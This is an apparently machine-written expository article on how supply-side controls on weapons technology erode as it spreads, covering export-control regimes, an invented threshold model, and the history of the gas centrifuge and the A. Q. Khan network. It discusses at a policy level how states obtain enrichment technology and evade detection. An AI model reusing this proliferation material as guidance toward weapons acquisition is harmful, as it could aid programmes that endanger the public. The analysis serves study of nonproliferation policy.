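# How Controls on Weapons Technology Weaken as the Technology Spreads

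## Chokepoints and why their strength can change

Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are hard to make partly because some of what is needed to make them is hard to get. Governments have relied on this since the 1940s. They license the export of certain machines and chemicals, keep some designs secret, send inspectors into civilian plants and agree with other supplier countries to restrict certain sales. These supply-side controls limit access to the means of making weapons, whereas alliances and security guarantees aim to reduce the desire for them.

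Most supply-side controls depend on scarcity. Withholding a machine is useful only while the buyer can neither find it elsewhere nor build it. Scarcity declines as factories open in new countries, prices fall, and techniques that once required a national laboratory are taught in university courses. Diffusion is the process by which new users gain access to a technology. Erosion is the loss over time of a control's power to stop, delay or reveal a weapons programme. Diffusion tends to cause erosion, but a technology can spread widely while the control on it remains partly effective.

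### What makes a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a material, machine, service or skill that a weapons programme needs and that few suppliers can provide, so that governments can control it. It is usable only if going without it would seriously set the programme back, the suppliers are few enough to agree among themselves, and someone can detect its movement, whether from a crate at a border, an order in a company's books or a gap in a plant's inventory.

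The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, applies much the same test. Its list of dual-use items, meaning goods, technology and software with both civilian and weapons uses, includes only those that are "significant" and "controllable". Electricity does not qualify, although every programme needs it. The quoted terms come from the group's history of itself, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, circulates to governments. The current edition is *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (IAEA, 2026).

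In *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, found that the United States was the only producer of very few of the technologies useful to weapons programmes. A chokepoint therefore usually belongs to a small group of countries, and it is only as strong as the controls of the group's least careful member.

The standard example of a chokepoint for nuclear weapons is the equipment that enriches uranium. Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the element with a different atomic weight) that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use uranium with a modestly higher share and bombs need a far higher one, but the same technology can produce both. Gas centrifuges, which spin at high speed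 to separate the isotopes, now do most of the enrichment.

All three features are present here. *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, a study Acton finished in 2016, cites an estimate of about 110 states with some ability to make the ordinary industrial components that go into nuclear plants. Yet by his count only fourteen operated enrichment plants, and he estimated that entering the field on a meaningful scale would cost a few hundred million dollars or more. Uranium is also countable. Outside a reactor, the mass of each isotope that enters a plant must equal the mass that leaves it or stays inside, so inspectors can check a plant's records against its stock. The check is never perfect, because measurements have errors and inspectors can only sample.

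Chemical weapons fit the idea of a chokepoint less well. The chokepoint is the precursors, the chemicals used to make a weapons agent. Many precursors have ordinary uses, such as in pesticides or plastics, and many firms can make them. A suspicious sale usually stands out because the chemical, the quantity and the customer don't match. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that controls could make it harder and more expensive to produce large quantities of good nerve agent safely, but were unlikely to stop a determined government.

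The clearest present-day chokepoint in biology is commercial DNA synthesis. DNA is a long chain of four chemical units whose order carries an organism's instructions, and specialist companies will make a strand in whatever order a customer specifies. Laboratories use these strands in work on vaccines and gene therapy. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, note that the same improvements in synthesis could help someone develop transmissible biological agents. A supplier can check both the order and the customer before shipping anything, a practice known as synthesis screening. Screening is limited because made-to-order DNA matters to only some routes to a biological weapon. In 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that export controls would not be a strong barrier to biological weapons, because food and drug companies everywhere used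 the basic equipment. Commercial DNA synthesis was then a small trade, and its growth created a chokepoint that had hardly existed before, so chokepoints can appear as well as fade.

### The institutions that hold them

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, concluded in 1968 and in force from 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards (inspections and accounting checks) on all their nuclear activities. It was less detailed about what exporters could sell. In 1971 a group of exporters, the Zangger Committee, began listing items whose sale should trigger safeguards. The list left out technology because the treaty's export provisions covered only materials and equipment.

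In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had sold it. Declassified papers in the Wilson Center's *The Making of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1974-1976* show that US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger conceded to his Canadian counterpart that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, since the United States had supplied heavy water. In 1975 seven countries, including the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They published guidelines in 1978 and then stopped meeting for over a decade. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's hidden nuclear programme, the group added a dual-use list in 1992. In 2004 it adopted a catch-all control, which lets governments require a licence for an unlisted item that may be intended for a nuclear weapons programme. The group now has 48 member governments, and its guidelines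 have no legal force of their own.

The Australia Group does the same work for chemical and biological weapons. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, recounts that a United Nations investigation of chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war had traced precursors and equipment to several western countries. Australia convened the first meeting in 1985 with fifteen countries and still chairs the group, which has grown to 42 states and the European Union. The group added biological items in 1991. Its members keep five common lists: precursors, chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. Russia belongs to the other export control groups but has never joined this one.

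Two treaties ban the weapons themselves. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, forbids its members to help others acquire such weapons and requires them to enforce the ban at home. It has no inspectorate, and governments were still discussing how to verify compliance in 2026. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997, has inspectors who visit civilian chemical plants. Acton regards these inspections as the only arrangement directly comparable to nuclear safeguards. The convention also sorts chemicals into schedules. Chloropicrin, a choking agent with civilian uses, is in Schedule 3. In June the Australia Group (2026) asked all countries to control chloropicrin exports strictly, after allegations of its use against Ukraine.

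National officials, not these bodies, grant or refuse export licences under national law, which United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 has required every state to have since 2004. For nuclear-related exports from the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses equipment and material, the Department of Energy handles technology and assistance, and the Department of Commerce covers dual-use items, according to the commission's leaflet *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group notify one another when they refuse a dual-use sale, and they undertake not to approve the same transfer without consulting the government that refused it. This is meant to stop a buyer refused by one member from simply going to another.

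Export refusals are rare. In 1992 the US Department of Commerce approved exports worth $319.5 million of items controlled for chemical or biological weapons reasons and denied 24 applications worth $7.4 million. These figures cannot measure what the controls achieved, because exporters who expect a refusal often don't apply.

### Four things a control can do

A control can prevent a programme from getting what it needs, delay it, raise its costs, or reveal it. People often argue about whether a control "works" as though it had only one of these purposes.

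Outright prevention is the least common result of export controls. The Office of Technology Assessment said that controls cannot completely block the spread of these weapons, though they can close off particular routes. Its report says that controls stopped the transfer of solid-fuel missile technology from Argentina to Iraq, and that Pakistan had to abandon its attempt to produce plutonium when foreign help ended. Pakistan then got its bomb material by enriching uranium instead, so closing one route did not prevent it from getting a weapon.

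Defenders of controls mostly claim that they delay weapons programmes. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that denials of foreign technology probably slowed the Argentine and Brazilian nuclear programmes until both countries were ready to give them up, and that without controls Iraq might have had nuclear weapons before it invaded Kuwait in 1990. These are reasonable guesses about what would have happened without controls. The office concedes in the same report that the cost and delay that controls impose are probably impossible to quantify.

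Controls raise the buyer's costs in several ways. The buyer has to find an unscrupulous seller and pay more. Illicit deals may supply only a few machines when the programme needs many. Smuggled equipment comes without spare parts or technical help, and the buyer may have to use a more expensive way of making the same material. A rich government can absorb these costs, but a poor one or a small group may not be able to.

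Finally, a control can reveal a weapons programme. Licence applications leave a record of who wanted what, and one exposed deal can lead investigators to the whole programme. Acton repeats a common comparison of IAEA safeguards to burglar alarms rather than door locks, since inspectors can report early that a state is using its nuclear material for a bomb but cannot physically stop it. The IAEA's board formally found North Korea in breach of its obligations in 1994, twelve years before its first nuclear test, but other governments did not manage to use the warning to stop the programme. In Iraq before 1991, safeguards failed to give any warning because inspectors had little authority to look beyond the sites that the government declared.

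These effects can weaken at different rates. Prevention can end suddenly if one supplier outside the group is willing to sell. Delay and cost shrink more gradually, because a buyer with a new source still has to install the equipment and learn to run it, and prices fall only as more sellers compete. The power to reveal can outlast the other three, so long as suppliers keep records and share them. But suspicious orders are harder to pick out when a dual-use item becomes common, and there is no order to see when a country makes the item at home. The American official George Vest recognised this limit at the start, writing in his assessment of the 1975 nuclear guidelines that they closed many loopholes but could not prevent "indigenous" development, meaning a programme that builds the technology itself without substantial foreign help.

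The Office of Technology Assessment thought five factors were decisive for export controls: the kind of weapon, the industrial level of the country seeking it, the general availability of the items, how well suppliers cooperate and how strictly they enforce the controls. Suppliers directly govern only the last two. Industrial level and availability shift with ordinary economic growth, whatever licensing officers do.

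### Equipment, written information and skill

"The technology has spread" can refer to the spread of machines, documents, or knowledge of how to do the work. Controls affect each differently.

Equipment is the easiest chokepoint to monitor because it is physical, crosses borders, breaks down and needs spare parts. It can also spread without the knowledge needed to make it. For example, enrichment plants in the United States and France use centrifuges designed by Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium, under terms that deny the plants' operators access to the classified design.

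Written information is easy to copy, and nobody can recall it. Iran, Pakistan and North Korea all run centrifuges derived from technology taken illicitly from Urenco. The drawings alone did not give them working plants, and Pakistan still had to rely heavily on smuggling and black-market purchases for its enrichment programme. The lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) cover technology as well as material and equipment. The Australia Group's members discussed controls on intangible transfers, such as files sent electronically, at their 2026 meeting, but such files do not pass through customs. Some information spreads without any transfer. When General Electric sought a licence for a plant to enrich uranium with lasers, Acton asked whether proof that the method was profitable would be enough to prompt other states to develop it themselves.

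Skill moves most slowly because it moves with people. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which practitioners learn by doing and can never fully write down. A user also needs absorptive capacity, meaning the money, staff, industry and organisation to put an acquired technology to work. Laser enrichment suggests how long this can take even for the best-equipped countries. The United States had a long history of enriching uranium, faced no export controls and was willing to pay, yet it spent 27 years and more than $2 billion on its own version before the company in charge abandoned it in 1999. The company stopped for commercial reasons, and a government indifferent to cost might have carried on.

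## The argument that controls weaken with time, and the case against it

The idea that controls on weapons technology work only for a limited time is as old as the controls. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, the former British diplomat Peter Jenkins recalls that Niels Bohr, Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, warned that controls could be only a temporary hurdle. They expected lasting protection to come from politics.

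Kemp (2014), a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former adviser to the US State Department, studied about twenty national efforts to develop the gas centrifuge, along with formerly secret American and British government studies. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, he concluded that nearly every state could already build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help and without materials that exporters could control. A hidden centrifuge plant would also be very hard to detect.

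### The erosion argument

The general argument, of which Kemp's is the nuclear case, has three premises and two conclusions.

1. What a basic weapon requires stays the same.
2. General industrial ability rises, so tools and skills that were once rare become ordinary.
3. Costs fall and suppliers multiply, so a buyer can go elsewhere after a refusal.
4. The set of actors able to build the weapon therefore grows.
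5. The delay that a control imposes therefore shrinks.

Kemp's evidence mainly concerns the claims that the technology needed for a weapon stays fixed and that states become more able to build one. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes his summary that the necessary technologies "have remained static" while states' own capabilities have "steadily grown" for half a century. However, the requirement is fixed only for a crude weapon. The Office of Technology Assessment noted in 1994 that smaller, lighter or more powerful bomb designs need additional technology. A state that wants a warhead to match a rival's missile force must therefore meet a higher requirement than the one Kemp describes.

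Other writers developed the premise about suppliers. Ellis, a specialist on weapons proliferation, observed in *Beyond Nonproliferation* (2001) that "secondary" suppliers, often less developed countries, were growing in number and skill, and that traditional nonproliferation tools had little effect on them. In *Proliferation Rings* (2004), Braun and Chyba described Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Libya trading nuclear and missile technology, directly or through private middlemen. They warned that if these rings developed fully, members would build their own manufacturing bases, trade for whatever each still lacked and make export controls moot. Along the way, the trade would make weapons cheaper and faster to acquire and leave other governments less time to react.

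### A threshold model

A simple model makes the role of each premise clearer. In the model, each country has a capability score that combines its money, industry and engineers, and a basic weapon requires a fixed score, R. A control raises the required score by K, to R + K, because the country has to make or smuggle what it cannot buy. If the country's score rises by g points a year, the control delays it by K/g years.

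All the numbers in this example are invented. The scores of 150 countries follow a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of them are between 25 and 55. R is 70, and every score rises by one point a year. The table shows how many countries could build the weapon with no control, with a control whose burden stays at 15 points, and with a control whose burden falls from 15 points to 10 and then to 5.

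| Year (invented example) | Average score | No control | Constant burden | Falling burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 55 | 24 | 3 | 7 |
| 30 | 70 | 75 | 24 | 55 |

The number of capable countries rises slowly at first and then quickly, because most countries have similar, middling technical ability and reach the required level at about the same time. A long period in which few countries become capable is therefore weak evidence that a control will keep working.

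The model also shows a gap in the argument. With a constant burden, the control delays every country by 15 years, whether the control is new or decades old. As ability rises, more and more countries get past the delay, but the delay itself shortens only if K falls or g rises. K falls when new suppliers appear outside the control or when an ordinary product can replace a restricted one. In the falling-burden case, a country that would have been capable at the start is delayed by about eleven years, and one that would have been capable in year 30 by less than four. So the conclusion that the delay shrinks depends on the premise about costs and suppliers, or on industrial growth speeding up.

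Kemp's claim about the basic centrifuge implies that K is already small for that machine, since its builder needs little that exporters can withhold. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s.

Kemp doesn't want to abolish controls. He accepts that they still limit access to high-performance centrifuges and other ways of making bomb material, and that they force a state to develop its machines at home and spend time fixing the faults that follow. He names Libya and possibly Iraq as states that find it hard to run a research and development programme at all, and he thinks controls made their internal weaknesses worse. In the model, a state with poor institutions has a low g, so the same burden holds it back for longer.

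He also doesn't expect every capable state to build a bomb. Most, including Italy and Sweden, have stopped short, and he attributes this to their ties with countries that oppose proliferation and to norms against the weapons. He recommends reducing states' motives by easing the security threats that make them want a bomb and lowering the prestige of having one. Jenkins applied the argument to the 2014 negotiations with Iran. He asked whether, if restrictions on centrifuges can only ever be a hurdle, it was essential for the United States and the European Union to insist on a dramatic cut in the number Iran was running.

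### Money and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a 2010 book on how new ways of fighting spread, Michael Horowitz argues that an adopter needs both the money to buy or build a technology and an organisation able to change its recruiting, training or operations to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. A single capability score does not separate these two requirements, and the difference matters because a fall in price removes only the financial obstacle.

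A review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in Strategic Studies Quarterly summarises cases showing that the two requirements do not always go together. Aircraft carriers demand a great deal of both, and most navies countered them with submarines and anti-ship missiles instead of building their own. Suicide bombing demanded mainly organisational change. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, older organisations with established and successful methods, did not adopt it, while al-Qaeda did.

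Nuclear weapons fit the case against erosion less well. Horowitz rates them as very expensive but organisationally easy to adopt, so cost was the main thing that kept them rare. He accepts that information has spread, that more scientists have nuclear experience and that the financial burden has fallen, which "opened the door to new adopters". A state can also spread the spending over many years. This is close to Kemp's position, but Horowitz adds that many states that could have built a bomb relied on the United States for protection and accepted alliance obligations in return.

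His organisational requirement concerns the armed forces that adopt a weapon. Building one also requires capable laboratories, factories and ministries, and if those improve more slowly than national income, the threshold model overstates the number of capable states. In the invented example, if only one country in five at any given score could run such a programme, the 75 countries of year 30 would fall to 15.

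### Four stages of spread

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery (2025), in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, makes the fullest case against the claim that controls weaken with time. Since the 1950s, the number of countries able to build nuclear weapons has grown much faster than the number that have them. He argues that earlier waves of technology did not produce runaway proliferation, so people should be sceptical of predictions that the next one will.

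He explains the record by dividing the spread of a technology into four stages:

- **Diffusion**: new users gain access to the technology. Export controls, sabotage, cyber security and better monitoring can limit this.
- **Adoption**: users put the technology into production. They often fail because they lack tacit knowledge or absorptive capacity, or because a complex technology makes mistakes easy to commit and hard to diagnose.
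- **Integration**: users rebuild an existing programme around the technology. A programme designed for one way of enriching uranium may struggle to change to another, and bad government or weak motivation can stall the change.
- **Stabilisation**: other states act to contain or reverse the spread, through arms control, stronger norms or measures that build confidence.

The argument that controls weaken with time is mostly about the diffusion of technology, but a state can have access to everything on a control list and still fail to adopt or integrate it. Montgomery cites research finding that regimes built around one ruler seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than others but succeed less often. He also cites a count of at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002, which had limited success, and notes that the governments that ask for help are often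 the least able to use it.

Montgomery's test case is the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who took centrifuge designs from Urenco and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. This trade alarmed Braun and Chyba, but Montgomery counts its net effect as a success for nonproliferation. The designs were incomplete and described a machine that Urenco had already dropped. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler design to pursue it. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that this took Pakistan six years, compared with an average of two for simple centrifuges developed at home. Khan's customers had the same problems. Because they all used the same parts, American and British intelligence agencies could follow the shipments, and in 2003 the agencies stopped a cargo on its way to Libya. Exposing the network revealed the buyers' plans as well as Pakistan's and led to stricter export controls.

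Some of this evidence supports Kemp's argument. If states that develop a simple centrifuge at home finish in a third of the time, foreign help is a poor shortcut, but denying it also does little to stop them. The Khan buyers may have been slow because they chose the wrong route, and a later programme could learn from that. North Korea did better than the other buyers because it chose a better design, and it was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Montgomery points out that North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the network did not speed up its first bomb much. He grants that the centrifuges have no doubt enlarged its stockpile.

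Montgomery borrows the term "quasi-homeostasis" from the political scientist Robert Jervis to describe the overall pattern, in which opponents respond to each other's moves and so cancel much of the change. Governments tightened the export control system after the discoveries in Iraq in 1991 and again after the Khan affair, and Montgomery expects them to do the same if a new tool makes weapons much easier to build. In the threshold model, this means governments can raise K again after it falls.

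That response depends on discovery. Governments reacted to Iraq and to Khan because they found out, in Iraq's case only after a war. Kemp worries about a programme that buys nothing abroad and occupies a small building, which would give them little to react to. Montgomery answers that such plants still leave traces. He says that the heat from an enrichment plant probably led outside analysts to a covert North Korean site called Kangson, and that satellite images now let people without security clearances search for such places. The two men disagree largely about how often states find hidden plants in time, which cannot be worked out from a list of the plants that were found.

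Montgomery extends his argument to three newer technologies. 3D printing, which builds parts in layers from a digital file, could help a programme hide some of its activity or get around sanctions. But operators need a lot of skill, some of the powders they use are already controlled, and an order for powders can serve as a warning. A 2017 study that he cites found no evidence that 3D printing had increased the risk from weapons of mass destruction. Remote sensing helps inspectors find facilities, but it also lets proliferators learn what inspectors can see. Artificial intelligence might speed up the prototyping of centrifuge parts, but it might also help identify the sites where someone is making them. He expects the net effect of these technologies to be small. For AI, he mostly infers this from older technologies, since the technical studies of AI that he cites date from 2020 and 2021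 and cover only its use for detection.

### Controls as a way of buying time

The Office of Technology Assessment took a position between these two. It judged that export controls were unlikely to stop a determined state in the long run but could buy time for other measures to work. The office accepted much of the erosion argument twenty years before Kemp's article.

South Africa, one of the office's examples, built six nuclear weapons and then gave them up. The office thought that without controls the country might have built dozens, and might then have been more reluctant to give them up. So a control that fails to prevent a first weapon can still affect how many follow. The office wrote only that "one can easily imagine" this outcome, so the example is conjecture and weak evidence.

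Controls delay some weapons longer than others. The office thought controls were most likely to work against nuclear weapons, because bomb material is difficult and costly to produce. It expected controls on chemical weapons to become less useful as industry spread. Rising safety and environmental standards were also leading ordinary chemical plants to install equipment that only makers of the most toxic compounds had once used. The office hoped that inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention would partly make up for this.

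Janne Nolan and John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, drew a more radical conclusion. They told Congress in 1993 that export controls were increasingly ineffective. They wanted to cut the controls drastically and seek international agreement on much more openness in trade and industry. In effect, they would have given up some ability to block the spread of weapons technology in order to remain able to detect it.

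Controls can also shorten the delay they create. Some critics told the office that refusing to sell an item may lead a country to develop it at home, which permanently removes the burden of the control. Montgomery also worries that restricting a machine may draw attention to its military value, though he adds that selling it can create a useful dependence on the seller. The value of delay depends on what governments do with it. Argentina and Brazil gave up their programmes during a delay that controls may have created. Kemp would add that delay alone changes nothing if the state still feels threatened.

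Iraq shows how hard it is to choose between these accounts. The office thought controls may have delayed Iraq's bomb, while Kemp suspects the country's own institutions were the main limit. Both could be true, and the delay is consistent with either explanation.

The table shows what each view implies. Kemp and Horowitz wrote about particular technologies, and some entries, especially those on new tools, extend their reasoning beyond those technologies.

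| View | Programme length | Number of successes | Effect of new tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion (Kemp) | Shorter for states that start later, except where institutions are weak | More states able to build; actual weapons depend on motives | Make more states capable and shorten delays |
| Adoption capacity (Horowitz) | Shorter for states with both money and a suitable organisation | Grows slowly as costs fall; allies with protection abstain | Large only if they ease whichever requirement is holding the user back |
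| Quasi-homeostasis (Montgomery) | Little lasting change; borrowed designs can lengthen it | Stays low as other states respond | Small on balance, since they also help detection |
| Buying time (Office of Technology Assessment) | Longer than without controls, by an amount that is hard to measure | Fewer and later; some states give up in the interval | Depend on how many countries supply them and whether those countries cooperate |

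## How the gas centrifuge spread, from the 1940s to today

The gas centrifuge is the best case for testing these views. It began as an abandoned wartime experiment and became the world's main method of enriching uranium. Governments tried to restrict it for most of that time, yet four countries got their centrifuges largely through one theft.

### From Virginia to the Soviet Union and back

Early in the American bomb project, many scientists thought the centrifuge was the best hope for separating uranium isotopes. The method received much of the early money for isotope separation, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and the physicist Jesse Beams led most of the work at the University of Virginia. In 1941 Beams and his colleagues became the first people known to have separated uranium isotopes with a centrifuge. But the machines used a great deal of energy and soon broke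 down. The US Army ended its support in January 1944, according to the Nuclear Museum, and the project turned to gaseous diffusion, which repeatedly forces uranium gas through porous barriers.

Gaseous diffusion worked, but only on an enormous scale. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak, covered forty-four acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. These figures come from Kemp's 2014 article, as reproduced in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). A poor country could not afford such a plant, and no country could easily hide one. For years, people pictured a plant like this when they thought of enrichment.

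Meanwhile the Soviet Union had gathered scientists, technicians and whole laboratories from defeated Germany and its neighbours. According to Jack Boureston's 2004 history in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the physicist Manfred von Ardenne got one of them, the Austrian Gernot Zippe, out of a detention camp in 1946 and brought him to an institute at Sukhumi on the Black Sea. Zippe ran experiments there under another German, Max Steenbeck. The group developed a short centrifuge that ran reliably and was much simpler than any then being developed in the United States or Germany.

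Outsiders were slow to see this. In 1955 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) wrote up an interview with a German prisoner who had come home from the institute. He had seen little progress, and he quoted a colleague who doubted that anyone would ever use centrifuges on an industrial scale. The interview is among the declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). The United States had led the field but then decided that centrifuges could not compete with its diffusion plants (Kemp, *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*, 2009).

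The Soviet Union released Zippe from captivity in the summer of 1956, and American intelligence agents intercepted him, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. Early in 1957 he briefed the US Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge of nuclear energy, and he also went to work for a German company. At a conference that year he realised how far ahead his Soviet team had been, and he took out a patent. From 1958 to 1960 he worked with Beams in Virginia and reproduced the Soviet machine there, while the university, the commission, the German company and the West German atomic ministry exchanged results. Export licensing could not have stopped this transfer, because Zippe carried the design in his memory.

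A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so a useful plant links many into a cascade, in which each stage passes its output to the next. It was still unclear whether anyone could make this work. In February 1960, analysts at Union Carbide, which ran the Oak Ridge laboratory for the government, wrote that there was no indication that anyone had run even two connected machines. The company then answered the question itself through a government-funded project to learn what the centrifuge meant for costs and the spread of weapons. According to Kemp, whom the National Security Archive quotes, a team of no more than 15 people learned to make every component in-house and had a cascade working within 15 months.

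That result shows that experts can build the basic machine with little labour. It is weaker evidence about what a developing country could do, because the team had Zippe's design and the industrial resources of one of the world's most experienced enrichment contractors, and nobody was trying to stop it from buying parts.

### The secrecy agreement of 1960

American officials had already tried once to keep centrifuges from another country. In 1954 Brazil's National Research Council secretly sent three chemists to West Germany to learn about centrifuges from Wilhelm Groth, who had worked on them for the Nazi nuclear project. Brazil also asked openly to buy three small machines. West Germany was still under Allied occupation, and the State Department had the occupation authorities refuse the sale as "contrary to U.S. interests", according to declassified records described in *The Gas Centrifuge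 Secret* (Burr, 2015). The machines would have needed many years to produce enough material for a bomb.

The Allies refused the sale under powers they were about to give up, and by 1960 Brazil had bought a number of centrifuges anyway. This first attempt to withhold the technology delayed Brazil by a few years at most, and Brazil may never have wanted a bomb.

The problem looked much larger after Zippe's work in Virginia. Union Carbide's analysts concluded that it would "not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant that could supply a few weapons. Official estimates from 1960 and 1964 put the time needed at five to nine years, depending on the country's industry and what help it had. An Atomic Energy Commission official told the State Department that another 20 to 30 countries had the skills to develop the machine. The commission's staff thought a country seeking nuclear weapons would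 find a centrifuge plant slightly more attractive than a plutonium reactor, partly because it was easier to hide.

The United States could classify its own centrifuge research, but this would achieve little if a buyer could read the same results in a German journal. The commission thought West Germany had the most advanced programme outside the Soviet bloc, and the Dutch were making progress too. Both countries worked in the open, and both wanted to make fuel for power reactors and stop depending on American supplies.

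In 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter and Atomic Energy Commission chairman John McCone asked the British, Dutch and West German governments to classify new centrifuge research and restrict exports. West Germany objected that a secret uranium programme would look like a breach of its promise not to make nuclear weapons. It agreed on condition that the talks stay confidential, and German officials were furious when the details reached a trade publication. After more leaks in October, West Germany announced that it would classify the work. The Dutch followed early in 1961. Officials later called the arrangement a "gentlemen's agreement", and it has remained in effect since.

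Few of the people involved expected secrecy to achieve much. British experts argued that enough research was already public for a country to build inefficient centrifuges that could still produce bomb material. McCone said that an industrial country such as Switzerland could develop the machine if it chose. He thought controlling the secret "might be an almost entirely impossible thing" but was "worth trying". The leaks also gave the centrifuge more publicity than ever before. Time's *Atoms at Retail* quoted Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee as saying that weapons-grade material was now within reach "of not just a few but of many nations".

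The governments tightly restricted access to the newer work. Burr cites a 1967 task force report that counted only 495 Americans with clearance for centrifuge information in late 1966, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and over 500,000 for nuclear weapons. But the agreement came after the basic design had already spread. It protected the longer, more productive machines that companies were about to develop, which mattered much more to a company selling reactor fuel than to a government wanting one or two bombs. This history fits Kemp's view that controls still limit access to high-performance centrifuges.

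### Urenco and the theft

West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970 to develop the centrifuge together, and their industrial partners founded Urenco the next year. European governments feared that the American near-monopoly on enriched uranium could leave their reactors without fuel. Urenco succeeded commercially, as did the Soviet plants that grew out of the programme Zippe had worked in.

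Laughter (2007) estimated in *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs*, written for the US government's Oak Ridge laboratory, that centrifuges provided about 31 million of the world's 53 million units of annual enrichment capacity by 2007. These units measure the effort of separating isotopes. Russia's four plants had about 20 million. Pakistan's had between 15,000 and 20,000, less than a thousandth of the world's centrifuge capacity, although Pakistan had been making bomb material for years. A government can therefore supply a small arsenal with a plant too small to register in the commercial market, which is a problem for any control that relies on watching trade.

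Commercial success also brought in more contractors, including a Dutch laboratory that employed A. Q. Khan and did work for Urenco's Dutch partner. A veteran of the programme told Boureston that the partner was in a hurry to set up a machine of German design after the treaty, and Khan got access to a large amount of its design data. The Dutch government had agreed in 1961 to keep centrifuge research secret, but it had not made sure that a subcontractor's staff saw only what they needed. Khan left for Pakistan in 1975 with information on several designs.

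Pakistan decided to seek nuclear weapons in about 1972. The United States and its allies made only half-hearted attempts to slow the programme because they put Cold War priorities first. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

The Dutch government investigated the theft from 1975 to 1980 and tightened its own security. Boureston observes that nobody applied the lesson more widely. In the early 1990s investigators confirmed that two German experts from a company linked to Urenco had given know-how to Iraq. Urenco carried out a full security review and sharply limited what outside consultants and contractors could see only after that. Controls tightened after each discovery, as one would expect from Montgomery's account, but the second loss came through much the same security gap as the first.

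### The customers

Khan went on to sell what he had acquired. The table sets out what each country got from abroad and what came of it.

| Country | What came from abroad | What followed | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Designs taken from Urenco's Dutch partner; equipment bought through secret networks | Enriched uranium for its own weapons; tests in 1998 | Dutch inquiry from 1975; Western intelligence |
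| Iran | Blueprints in about 1987; some 2,000 components; better designs in the 1990s | Twelve years before it moved on from single machines; large plant from the 2000s | An opposition group named the Natanz site in 2002 |
| Libya | Assembled machines and parts from 1997; an order for 10,000 more | No working plant; gave up the programme in 2003 | American and British intelligence followed the shipments |
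| North Korea | Designs, a few assembled machines and a shopping list, mostly in the late 1990s | Its own production of parts, probably by 2009 | Orders for aluminium tubes; traces of enriched uranium on samples |

Iran told the IAEA in 2003 that its programme had begun in 1985. Until 1997 its engineers concentrated on getting a centrifuge to operate at all. They realised that the original design was poor but could not test a new one until 2009, as Montgomery notes. The stock of older machines still grew. When Jenkins wrote in 2014, Iran had 19,000 centrifuges, and its negotiators were arguing about how many it could run.

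In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites. The IAEA estimated that Iran then held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, far above the level that power reactors use. Iran was by then making its own centrifuges, and Israel and the United States evidently did not think that sanctions or export controls would contain the programme.

The evidence on North Korea was thin for a long time. In 2004 China still doubted that it had an enrichment programme. In 2010 North Korean officials showed a visiting American nuclear scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall of centrifuges at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex. In September 2024 state media published photographs of its leader, Kim Jong Un, walking between rows of machines. North Korea has not invited IAEA inspectors back since it expelled them in 2009, so nobody outside the country can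 say with confidence how many centrifuges it runs.

### Kemp's comparison of programmes

Khan's customers are the famous cases, and Kemp's contribution was to compare them with the others. He and his colleagues interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

The published totals differ slightly. The article's abstract refers to centrifuge development in twenty countries, whereas Kemp told MIT News that he had studied 21 programmes. Both can be right if one country had two programmes. Jenkins says that thirteen of twenty states, or 65 per cent, did without outside help. Nextgov reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", a slightly different test, and 14 of 21 is 67 per cent. On either count, about two-thirds of known programmes succeeded largely on their own, and Kemp's argument does not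 depend on which count is exact.

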